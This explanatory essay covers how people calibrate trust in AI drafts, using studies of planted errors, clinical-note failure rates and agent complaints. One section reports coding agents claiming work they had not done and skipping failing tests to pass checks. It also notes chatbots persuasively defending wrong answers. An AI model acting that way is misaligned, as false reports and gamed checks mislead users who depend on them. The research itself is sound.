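# How users calibrate trust in AI-drafted work through known failure patterns

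## What does it mean to trust an AI draft the right amount?

Trust in AI-drafted work is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right on the task at hand. People ask an AI system, today usually a large language model (a program that generates text from patterns learned in a vast body of writing), for a first version of a message, a clinical note, a legal brief, a report or a piece of code. They then decide whether to send the draft as it stands, check some of it, rewrite it or throw it away. Psychologists and engineers developed most of the vocabulary for that decision before language models existed, by studying pilots, ships' crews and factory operators who used automatic equipment. AI researchers have since adopted that vocabulary and found that in places it fits drafts badly.

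### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the standard distinction between trust and reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, which for a draft means using all or part of it. Lee and See borrow from social psychology the idea that beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act unless something gets in the way, as often happens. For example, a nurse may trust a note-writing tool and still type the note herself because opening the tool takes longer. A junior lawyer may distrust a draft and file it anyway because the deadline is in ten minutes.

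People can underestimate an aid's reliability and still follow it when they should not. *Automation* describes an experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka ran for NASA in the 1990s, in which 80 students completed simulated flights. Half of the students had a computerised aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid was right 94% of the time, and the students knew that it could err and that their gauges could not. Afterwards they put its reliability at about 82%, so if anything they underestimated it. Yet on the six occasions when the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges, they obeyed it 3.92 times on average. An estimate of reliability is strictly a belief and not yet trust, and the students also had a tracking task that demanded constant attention, which may explain some of the obedience.

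*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found only a loose link between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, which means stated reliance accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations. A survey in which staff say they are wary of AI drafts is therefore weak evidence about what they send.

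### Calibration and the two ways to miss it

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They add two refinements that are important for drafts, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability, so someone who trusts an excellent tool and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A person with high functional specificity might trust an assistant's grammar but doubt its arithmetic, rather than hold one opinion of the whole assistant.

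Errors of reliance also come in two kinds. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as when a tenant sends her landlord an AI-drafted notice with the wrong moving-out date. Underreliance means rejecting or redoing output that is right, as when a man gets a correct letter cancelling his gym membership but spends half an hour writing his own because he doubts that the AI understood the contract. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code containing a security hole. Because overreliance is an act, that programmer has overrelied regardless of how he or she felt about the tool.

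Neither error is new. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automatic navigation failed, until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, so that people miss problems the aid fails to flag and follow its instructions even when other evidence contradicts them. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than a person. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, who found that people lose confidence in an algorithmic forecaster faster than in a human one after watching both make the same mistake. Experiments don't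 show that one tendency dominates, so the same advice won't suit everyone. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found that people both underused AI that would have helped them and over-relied on deficient systems.

### Counting right and wrong drafts

To measure calibration, we need to know whether each draft was right and whether the user accepted it. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu arrange these combinations in a two-by-two matrix in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, their 2024 synthesis of about 50 papers for Microsoft. The table below fills in such a matrix with invented numbers for two imaginary users, Ana and Ben, who receive the same 100 drafts.

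| | Ana accepts | Ana rejects | Ben accepts | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right drafts | 78 | 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 20 wrong drafts | 2 | 18 | 16 | 4 |
| All 100 drafts | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong drafts that a user accepts. Ana accepted 2 out of 20, or 10%, and Ben accepted 16 out of 20, or 80%. The underreliance rate is the share of right drafts that a user rejects. Ana rejected 2 out of 80, or 2.5%, and Ben rejected 16 out of 80, or 20%.

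Both of them accept 80 drafts in 100, so a manager who tracked only acceptance would see no difference between them. That rate equals the share of drafts that are right, which makes Ben's trust look well calibrated even though he accepts four in five of the right drafts and four in five of the wrong ones, just as he would if he chose at random. Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe the same problem in research practice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, they review 22 experiments on human reliance on AI and point out that two common measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, leave out whether the AI was correct.

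Researchers have measured both rates, though mostly on tasks with short, checkable answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems. They failed to use correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer had been correct. But when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the first rate rose to 64.5%.

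A user can have a high overreliance rate even when nearly all the drafts they accept are good. If an AI gets 98 drafts in 100 right and a user accepts all of them unread, the overreliance rate is 100%, because the user accepted both of the wrong ones. Whether that user made a mistake depends on how one grades decisions. Passi and colleagues describe a distinction, due to the researchers Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, between grading by outcome (was this output right?) and grading by strategy (was the AI likely to do better than the person here?). If a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI 99.999%, an unsure person does well to follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Calibration is a matter of strategy in this sense, so one accepted error is weak evidence about a user's trust. Several accepted errors on the same sort of draft are stronger evidence. The harm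 an error could do also matters, since accepting two wrong drafts unread is tolerable for lunch invitations but not for prescriptions.

### How a draft differs from a recommendation

The table treats each draft as right or wrong, as does most of the research behind it. An aid that recommends "approve the loan" or "reset the gauge" makes one claim, which the user accepts or rejects, but a draft makes many. If a clinical note has 20 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right (again, an illustration), the chance that the whole note is right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The tool gets nearly every statement right, yet about one note in five contains an error. A user who has heard only one of those numbers could easily trust the tool too much or too little.

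A draft can be partly right, so accepting it and rejecting it may both be wrong. If 19 of the 20 statements are sound and one gives the wrong dose, accepting the note passes on a dangerous error and rejecting it wastes 19 good statements. The sensible response is to fix the dose, but the table has no column for corrections. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the unit of reliance shifts with language models, since a person may adopt a draft's general direction while doubting one factual claim in it, or keep a sentence and change a word. They suggest measuring how much of an output a user adopts, for instance in words or suggestions. This records the editing but, like the acceptance rate, doesn't show whether the user relied on the right parts unless someone also marks which adopted parts were correct.

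A draft can also fail by leaving out something it should contain. A discharge summary may contain only true statements but omit the patient's penicillin allergy. Counting claim by claim does not help, because there is no claim on the page to accept or reject. To notice the omission, the reader has to know what belongs in the document before looking at it.

A draft may influence people even after they reject it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI suggestion went on to write text that resembled it in wording, structure and sentiment, even when they did not copy it. The study measured similarity, not errors, so it doesn't show how often a mistake in a discarded draft survives in the replacement. Most experiments on reliance deal with influence by having people write down their own answer first; 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. But people who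 ask for a draft have usually written nothing yet.

Length and polish also make it harder to trust a draft the right amount. Passi and colleagues note that long outputs take more effort to check, and that users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy instead of checking. A one-line recommendation gives them far fewer of these cues.

Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, draw a more radical conclusion from these differences. They argue that an essay has no measure of correctness against which to score reliance, so researchers should describe the different ways students use AI and stop asking whether they rely on it the right amount. This is persuasive for student essays, but less so for the drafts that cause most of the trouble at work, because someone can check whether a cited case exists or whether the dose in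 a medical note matches the prescription. The argument does hold for the parts of any draft that depend on taste or judgement, such as the tone of a condolence letter, where an "error" can only mean that the text does not do what its user wanted.

### Knowing where the AI fails

A user who judges drafts one by one needs some idea of when the AI goes wrong. Researchers call a person's working picture of a system, which is partial and sometimes mistaken, a mental model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to a user's guess at an AI's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. The paper's experiments used a simulated AI that judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The AI might, for example, fail on every small circle. A guess that is too narrow leads to overreliance, because a user who thinks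 the AI fails only on small red circles will accept its errors on small blue ones. A guess that is too broad leads to underreliance, as when a user who thinks it fails on all small shapes overrides good advice about small squares.

A general understanding of how AI works does not seem to replace knowing which mistakes to look for. For *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write cover letters with an AI writing assistant, after planting spelling and grammar mistakes in some of its suggestions. Some people watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the others watched one that also explained how it works. Those who learned how it works found the assistant easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers had expected the opposite, as had happened in their pilot with eight people, so the size of the effect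 deserves some caution. They suggest that feeling well informed may have made people less watchful. The experiment did not test the effect of teaching people which mistakes to look for, and there is separate evidence on that question.

Such people would need to learn a failure pattern, which is a describable kind of task or content on which an AI makes mistakes more often than usual. For example, an AI might get dates wrong when it summarises long email threads. A reader who knows only that the AI makes mistakes, as every AI does, doesn't know where to look. The research on this subject shares the idea that a user who knows where an AI fails can check there and save effort elsewhere. This applies Lee and See's concept of functional specificity.

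Suppose that 15 of the 20 wrong drafts in the invented set of 100 contain a wrong date and are otherwise fine. A user who checks every date, corrects the wrong ones and reads nothing else would let only five wrong drafts through, an overreliance rate of 25%, after looking at a line or two of each draft. Ana's rate of 10% is better, but Ana may have read every word. Which of them has chosen better depends on how much harm an error does, how valuable the reading time is, and whether the errors stay in the dates. If an update to the AI fixes the dates but introduces errors in names, the user who checks only dates will accept every one of the new errors.

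## How often do reviewers miss errors in AI drafts?

In the experiment closest to everyday drafting, 20 doctors missed about two thirds of the errors in AI-written replies to patients. Reviewers have done far better on at least one other kind of draft. Results like these are best compared by detection rate, the share of the errors in a set of drafts that a review finds. When every draft is simply right or wrong, the detection rate is 100% minus the overreliance rate, so in the earlier illustration Ana's was 90% and Ben's was 20%. Researchers need to know where all the errors are to calculate it, so they usually plant them.

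### Doctors answering patients

Biro and colleagues published the experiment with the 20 doctors in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They recruited practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 messages like those patients send through a clinic's website, each with an AI-generated reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it.

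Four of the 18 replies contained a planted error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one reply misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

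Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, a doctor missed 66.6% of them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study for clinicians. The miss rates were therefore similar across the four errors, with doctors overlooking a missed emergency about as often as a misspelled medicine. Either they read the dangerous messages no more closely than the others, or the extra care did not make up for those errors being harder to spot.

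For each of the four errors, seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent the reply unedited, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. Only one doctor corrected all four errors.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, 70% agreed that the drafts were accurate, and 75% (15 doctors) agreed that they were safe to use. Only one doctor in the group had sent no errors, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a draft that contained an error.

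Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound replies made the doctors less watchful. This fits older research on automation, but they did not vary the share of bad replies, so they could not test the idea. If they are right, doctors may do worse at catching errors in a clinic where errors are rarer than four in 18. But doctors might also be more careful at work, where they may know the patient and are responsible for what happens next. People tend to take more care when they know researchers are watching, but these doctors knew that no real patient would come to harm.

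The sample is also small. If 13 out of 20 doctors miss an error, the usual 95% interval for the true rate among similar doctors runs from about 41% to 85%. All 20 worked from AI drafts, so we don't know how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing the replies themselves. The experiment does show that practising doctors can read an AI draft, approve it and overlook a serious error, and that this is not rare.

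### Editing without checking

Much editing has nothing to do with errors, so the doctors who changed a reply but left its error in were not necessarily careless. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) watched nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly and revised others by telling the model what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. Telling the model what to change took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. A clinic therefore can't conclude that its staff are checking AI drafts for errors just because they edit most of them.

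Reviewers who handle a draft in certain ways tend to miss more errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolls and pastes of 77 people who worked with GPT-4, a model from 2023. They planted 11 errors in its summary of a 700-word science article, including a claim that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article said particulates. They planted 20 more in its suggestions for a trip to Copenhagen, such as wrong admission prices. Each person's score was the share of these errors that remained in the work they handed in.

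On the trip plan, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. Those who kept few errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text afterward. They also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the AI.

In a third task, ranking survival equipment, Liu and colleagues found nine participants who paused, questioned the model and then adopted its false ranking. The researchers had told the model to justify that ranking if anyone asked, so the result partly reflects their instructions. But chatbots also defend wrong answers without such instructions. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged AI output they believed was wrong, and the model responded with more persuasion. Asking the AI whether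 its draft is right is therefore a poor substitute for checking the source.

The laboratory conditions probably raised reliance on the AI. Liu and colleagues told participants to use it, set time limits tight enough that they would need it, and warned that anyone who did not take part seriously might be paid less. The link between pasting and missed errors is also a correlation, so someone who deliberately pasted more slowly might not catch any more errors.

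### Experience and writing first

Expertise makes reviewers less likely to accept AI errors, but they still accept some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating that they wrongly believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These percentages don't carry over to clinical notes, because a rating is a single recommendation rather than a draft, and few products on sale would be wrong 30% of the time.

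Reviewers may catch more errors in an AI draft if they have first done the work themselves. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) studied first-year students at Yale School of Medicine. In May 2025, all 104 of them examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a clinical note about the visit. Forty-seven then volunteered to receive a second note on the same visit from an AI scribe, Abridge's commercial tool for turning recorded consultations into notes. They submitted a revised version that drew on both notes. Trained raters who did not know which version was which scored ten sections of each note from 0 to 100.

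The revision changed little. The only notable difference was in the "chief complaint", the line that states why the patient came, where the average score dropped from 69.1 to 59.6. Full marks required the duration of the symptoms, which only 8 of the 47 AI notes included in that section. Talwalkar and colleagues think that some students copied the AI's brevity and lost the detail. That is plausible, but the drop only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and they made ten such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. Even if the AI notes had no effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result like this about 40% of the time.

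More than half of the volunteers (26 of 47) said that the AI note left out important details. These omissions were easier to notice because each student had already written a complete note to compare with the AI's, whereas a doctor who starts from the AI's note has to remember what is missing. Talwalkar and colleagues suggest that writing their own notes first may be why the students' quality held up, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI note first. It also measured the quality of whole notes, not the errors that students caught, so it gives no detection rate. Axios presented the study as a sign that AI scribes can help "only in tandem with professional reviewers", which goes well beyond the evidence because the reviewers were first-year students and nobody scored the AI notes on their own.

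The best result for human review comes from speech recognition, an older kind of software. *For the record*, a narrative review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a reduction of almost nine tenths, whereas Biro's doctors caught about a third of errors. The type of error may explain part of the difference. Misheard words often produce sentences that make no sense, which readers notice, while a language model's mistakes usually appear in sentences that read well. *For the record* also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

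### What readers go by instead

Readers often take fluency, length, a finished look and a confident tone as signs of accuracy. These cues have some value when the author is human, since a colleague who writes three assured paragraphs about kidney dosing has probably looked it up. They are less useful for AI drafts because a language model can write with the same assurance on any topic, even when it is wrong.

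*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell from the text alone whether a model's answer is right. The 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer and which users normally don't see.

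People tended to rate the answers as more reliable than they were, most clearly on the multiple-choice questions. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations left out some of the information inside the models that would have helped people judge the answers. In UC Irvine (2025), the university's announcement of the work's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers calls this "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

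In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Answers that began "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and people's judgements improved when the researchers selected wording that matched the model's internal confidence. Doubt in a draft is therefore useful if it reflects the model's actual confidence, but a uniformly confident tone hides the difference between the draft's strong and weak parts.

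Most of these participants knew little about the subjects, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who judged short answers were not allowed to look them up. A specialist with the source open should do better, but a reviewer who skims an AI draft in an unfamiliar area without opening the source is in much the same position as these participants.

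Explanations can mislead in a similar way. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies to find out whether people notice false information from the chatbots and assistants that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff. In one experiment they describe, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader a way to check it, as a source does. In another experiment, people who shopped for cars with an AI search tool reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

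Evidence from ordinary use suggests, though less firmly, that polish is another such cue. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, from one week in January 2026. Automated classifiers recorded whether users did things such as clarify their goal or check a fact. In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced a document, code or another finished product. Users in those conversations gave more direction at the start and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify what they wanted. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

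One explanation is that work that looks finished seems not to need questioning. Anthropic also suggests that people may ask for finished products in tasks where accuracy matters less, such as designing a web page, or may check them elsewhere, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague. The classifiers covered only the conversation, and they recorded whether a user raised a question, not whether the draft contained an error. Users in this sample did question finished-looking work less often, but they may have checked it just as much.

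The evidence is strongest for length and stated confidence, which Steyvers and colleagues deliberately varied. It is weaker for polish, and the studies in *Augmentation or erosion?* did not directly test whether fluent language makes clinicians more likely to accept bad advice.

### What reviewers catch in daily use

Almost no study measures how many errors people catch in their ordinary work. Hospitals have come closest to measuring this, because their record systems log what happens to each AI draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025. The trials in working clinics typically reported how often staff used the drafts, how much they edited them, how long the messages were and how much time the drafts saved. Clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit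 those they used.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at one large health system in New York City used only 19.4% of the drafts available to them between October 2023 and August 2024. The rate rose from 12% to 20% after staff refined the instructions given to the AI. Clinicians with a free choice may discard most of the bad drafts, in which case a simulation like Biro's, which makes them deal with every draft, exaggerates the danger. Or they may discard good and bad drafts alike because writing a short reply is quicker than reading a long one. The logs record whether someone used a draft but not whether it was right, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

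Even when researchers know which outputs were wrong, they rarely record how an error got through. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. A user may never suspect the error, may suspect it and not check, may check and fail to find it, or may have doubts and use the answer anyway. The doctors in Biro's study could have failed at any of these points. Blanchard and colleagues classify all 18 studies in their table as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. They found few studies of real organisations' chatbots in use.

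One of the 18 studies, a trial by Bean and colleagues, let errors arise naturally instead of planting them. It gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Those with AI help identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the models alone did so in 94.9%. The people with AI help did no better than those who used their usual sources. The scenarios were still invented, and the low score is not a detection rate either, because it combines cases where people accepted AI errors with cases where they never obtained good advice or did not follow it.

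To measure how often reviewers miss errors in everyday work, an organisation would have to compare a sample of finished documents with the AI's original drafts and the source material, then count the errors in the drafts and the errors that remained after review. That means paying someone to do the checking again, more thoroughly. Failures that become public are a poor substitute because they include only errors that someone found later, as when a judge discovers that a lawyer has cited a case that does not exist. They leave out the errors that reviewers caught and the ones that nobody has noticed yet.

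## What failure patterns do AI drafts have, and how are they recorded?

Almost everything recorded about how AI drafts fail comes from errors that somebody noticed. Researchers have published records of errors in clinical notes, replies to patients, code, and AI systems' reports on their own work. Most sort errors by kind, such as omissions and fabrications (content with no basis in the source or the world, which many researchers call hallucinations). A failure pattern also includes where to expect the error. A doctor who knows only that 18% of notes leave something out still has to check every note.

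### Clinical notes

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California drafted 7,545 clinic notes with an AI scribe. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report how the physicians rated 356 of those drafts for four kinds of error:

- An accidental inclusion is something people really said during the visit that the draft gets wrong or attaches to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medicine listed as the patient's.
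- An accidental omission is something the physician would have written down without the AI, such as a CT scan discussed in the visit.
- A fabrication is something nobody discussed, such as advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave.
- Bias is wording, or a gap, that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group.

The physicians scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. In the table, scores of 4 and 5 count as serious.

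| Kind of error | Drafts with it | Serious cases | Share serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 | 11% |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 | 22% |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 | 15% |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 50% |

Physicians had no concerns about 242 of the drafts (68%), and 19 (5.3%) contained at least one serious error. Omissions were the most common fault. Fabrications were about twice as likely to be serious, but with nine serious cases of one and seven of the other, that difference could easily be due to chance.

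The physicians rated their own notes, typically about four hours after the visit, without comparing them with a transcript. If a physician had also forgotten a detail that the AI left out, they would not have counted the omission. Some of the omissions they did count may have reflected personal taste, since each physician judged the notes against what they would have written. All 31 physicians were volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested.

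The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes, of which physicians left 143 (14.9%) untouched. Taylor and colleagues had not yet compared the edits with the ratings, so the pilot doesn't show whether the untouched notes were the sound ones. The questionnaire also didn't record each note's type, so the hospital learned how often the scribe left things out, but not whether it did so more often in, say, first visits than in follow-ups.

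Fabrications appear to have become much rarer in newer systems, and omissions less so. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (Hudon, 2026) collects results from earlier studies, some of which counted both fabrications and omissions.

| Who or what wrote it | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, clinical summaries | in 64% of summaries | in 50% of summaries |
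| GPT-4, clinical summaries | in 42% of summaries | in 47% of summaries |
| GPT-4 Turbo, discharge narratives | 0.23 per narrative | 1.75 per narrative |
| Physicians, discharge narratives | 0.31 per narrative | 0.86 per narrative |
| A model based on Llama 3, clinical notes | 1 in 50 notes | 6 in 50 notes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, clinical summaries | 2 in 100 summaries | 25 in 100 summaries |

These studies used different documents and different judges, so the rows don't form a clean trend. The table is also second-hand and has at least one error. Hudon lists the UC Davis counts of omissions and fabrications as not reported, but Taylor and colleagues give both. Even so, the twelve-to-one gap in the last row, from a 2026 study of a 2025 model, is hard to explain by differences in method.

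Doctors leave things out too, though in the discharge narratives they did so about half as often as GPT-4 Turbo. A summary has to leave out most of its source, so any writer, human or AI, will sometimes leave out something important. Checking for omissions takes longer than checking for fabrications, because the reader has to go through the source and look for each important fact in the draft.

### Replies to patients

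AI-drafted replies to patients have a different weakness. The best reply is often a question, but the draft may give advice instead. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a university news article from July 2026, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require a change in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. According to the article, the drafts were also often too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

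Dartmouth also reports that the researchers analysed 146,000 conversations, but they checked fewer AI drafts than that. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) explain that the conversations pair patients' messages with the replies clinicians sent. They used 144,000 to train models and built three test sets of 100 to 300 messages from the rest.

Researchers scored each AI draft by comparing it with a clinician's reply to the same message. Precision was the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall was the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. On 300 real messages, three small models with minimal instructions averaged a precision of 7% and a recall of 26%. A clinician editing such a draft would have to delete 93% of it and write about three quarters of the reply from scratch.

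Those figures understate the quality of the drafts. The models had only about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading systems, and a second clinician might have sent a different reply that was just as good. When Seegmiller and colleagues checked only whether a draft touched on the same themes as the clinician's reply, such as empathy or medical planning, recall rose to 74%. The models had particular trouble asking patients for more information. This is close to a usable failure pattern, because a nurse can recognise a message too vague to answer and be wary of a draft that answers it anyway.

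Earlier studies found similar faults. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, mostly of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one, the AI's replies to unhappy patients were about three times as long as the clinicians' replies. In another, physicians complained that drafts were too nice and too focused on visits. In a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

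Difficulty also mattered. In another of the 23 studies, Athavale and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer 20 simple administrative questions and 20 complex medical ones. All of its administrative answers were appropriate and complete, compared with 75% of its medical answers.

### Code and agents' reports

Programmers increasingly give whole tasks to agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own and then report what they did. The user has to decide whether to believe the report as well as whether to accept the code. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had handled a task. They sorted the complaints into 23 types and used a language model to find 6,623 examples.

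The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4% of examples). The next most common were that it ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) or departed from an agreed plan (11.5%). In another 10.3%, the agent reported doing something it had not done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. In 1.9%, the agent passed a check without meeting its purpose. For instance, an agent asked to make failing software tests pass marked them to be skipped.

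These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. When the researchers checked the search against their own reading, they found it had missed about a third of the relevant examples. Mittal and colleagues also deliberately left out cases in which an agent could not solve the problem, so the list gives little information about ordinary bugs.

In a later part of the study, users who had dealt with misleading reports tended to respond by checking the agent's work by hand. One participant routinely read the list of code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

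### Who keeps the records, and what they miss

An error log is a record of the errors found in an AI's drafts, sorted by kind. Few users keep a written one, so most rely on memory, which is a poor substitute. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and their answers covered 14 of the study's 23 types. Each participant then read descriptions and examples of five types, and each of the 23 types matched at least one participant's experience. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when first asked.

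How often people recalled a type of failure was unrelated to how many had experienced it (correlation −0.06). Participants rated more serious types as harder to notice (correlation −0.61), but each type had only 14 to 17 raters, who were judging short scenarios instead of catching real errors. If they were right, users' memories are least complete for the errors that do the most harm.

People also tend to think of failures they can see on the page. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025, 897 of whom used generative AI. About half read about a task, such as asking a chatbot for a nut-free recipe, and described something that could go wrong. Poor or unsatisfactory output came up in 27.8% of answers and fabrication in 26.7%. Few people mentioned problems with how developers collect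 data or whether they are open about a tool's limits. The survey shows which failures come to mind, but someone who can name fabrication as a risk may still miss it in a draft.

Institutions can ask staff for ratings, as UC Davis did, or count complaints. But complaints can fall without the drafts becoming more useful. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians gave fewer thumbs-down ratings after a change to the AI's instructions but used no more of the drafts than before.

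According to *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), developers usually monitor broad measures such as completion rates and satisfaction scores. Developers also publish system cards, which describe how a new model performed in tests before its release. These tests can reveal errors that no user has reported, but only on the kinds of task the developer thought to include, and a housing office's letters to tenants are unlikely to be among them.

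Potts and Sudhof tried to measure how many failures a log of user complaints would miss. They had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the user's messages made the failure plain, and the other 9% were mixed. In one common type of failure, the AI gave a plausible answer to a different request from the one the user had in mind.

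A user who says nothing may still have noticed the error. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message, and someone who gets a bad answer may just close the window. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without any sign from the user fell to 50%. A log of complaints omits any error the user doesn't mention, whether or not the user noticed it.

Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the users' requests to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority were still invisible. The drop is informative, but the invisibility was almost guaranteed because the test ended with the model's answer, before any user could object.

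Visible failures were especially associated with software development, where people can often run the code and see it break. A log of coding errors is therefore likely to be more complete than a log of errors in fiction or marketing copy. Invented case citations in legal briefs are well documented partly because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases.

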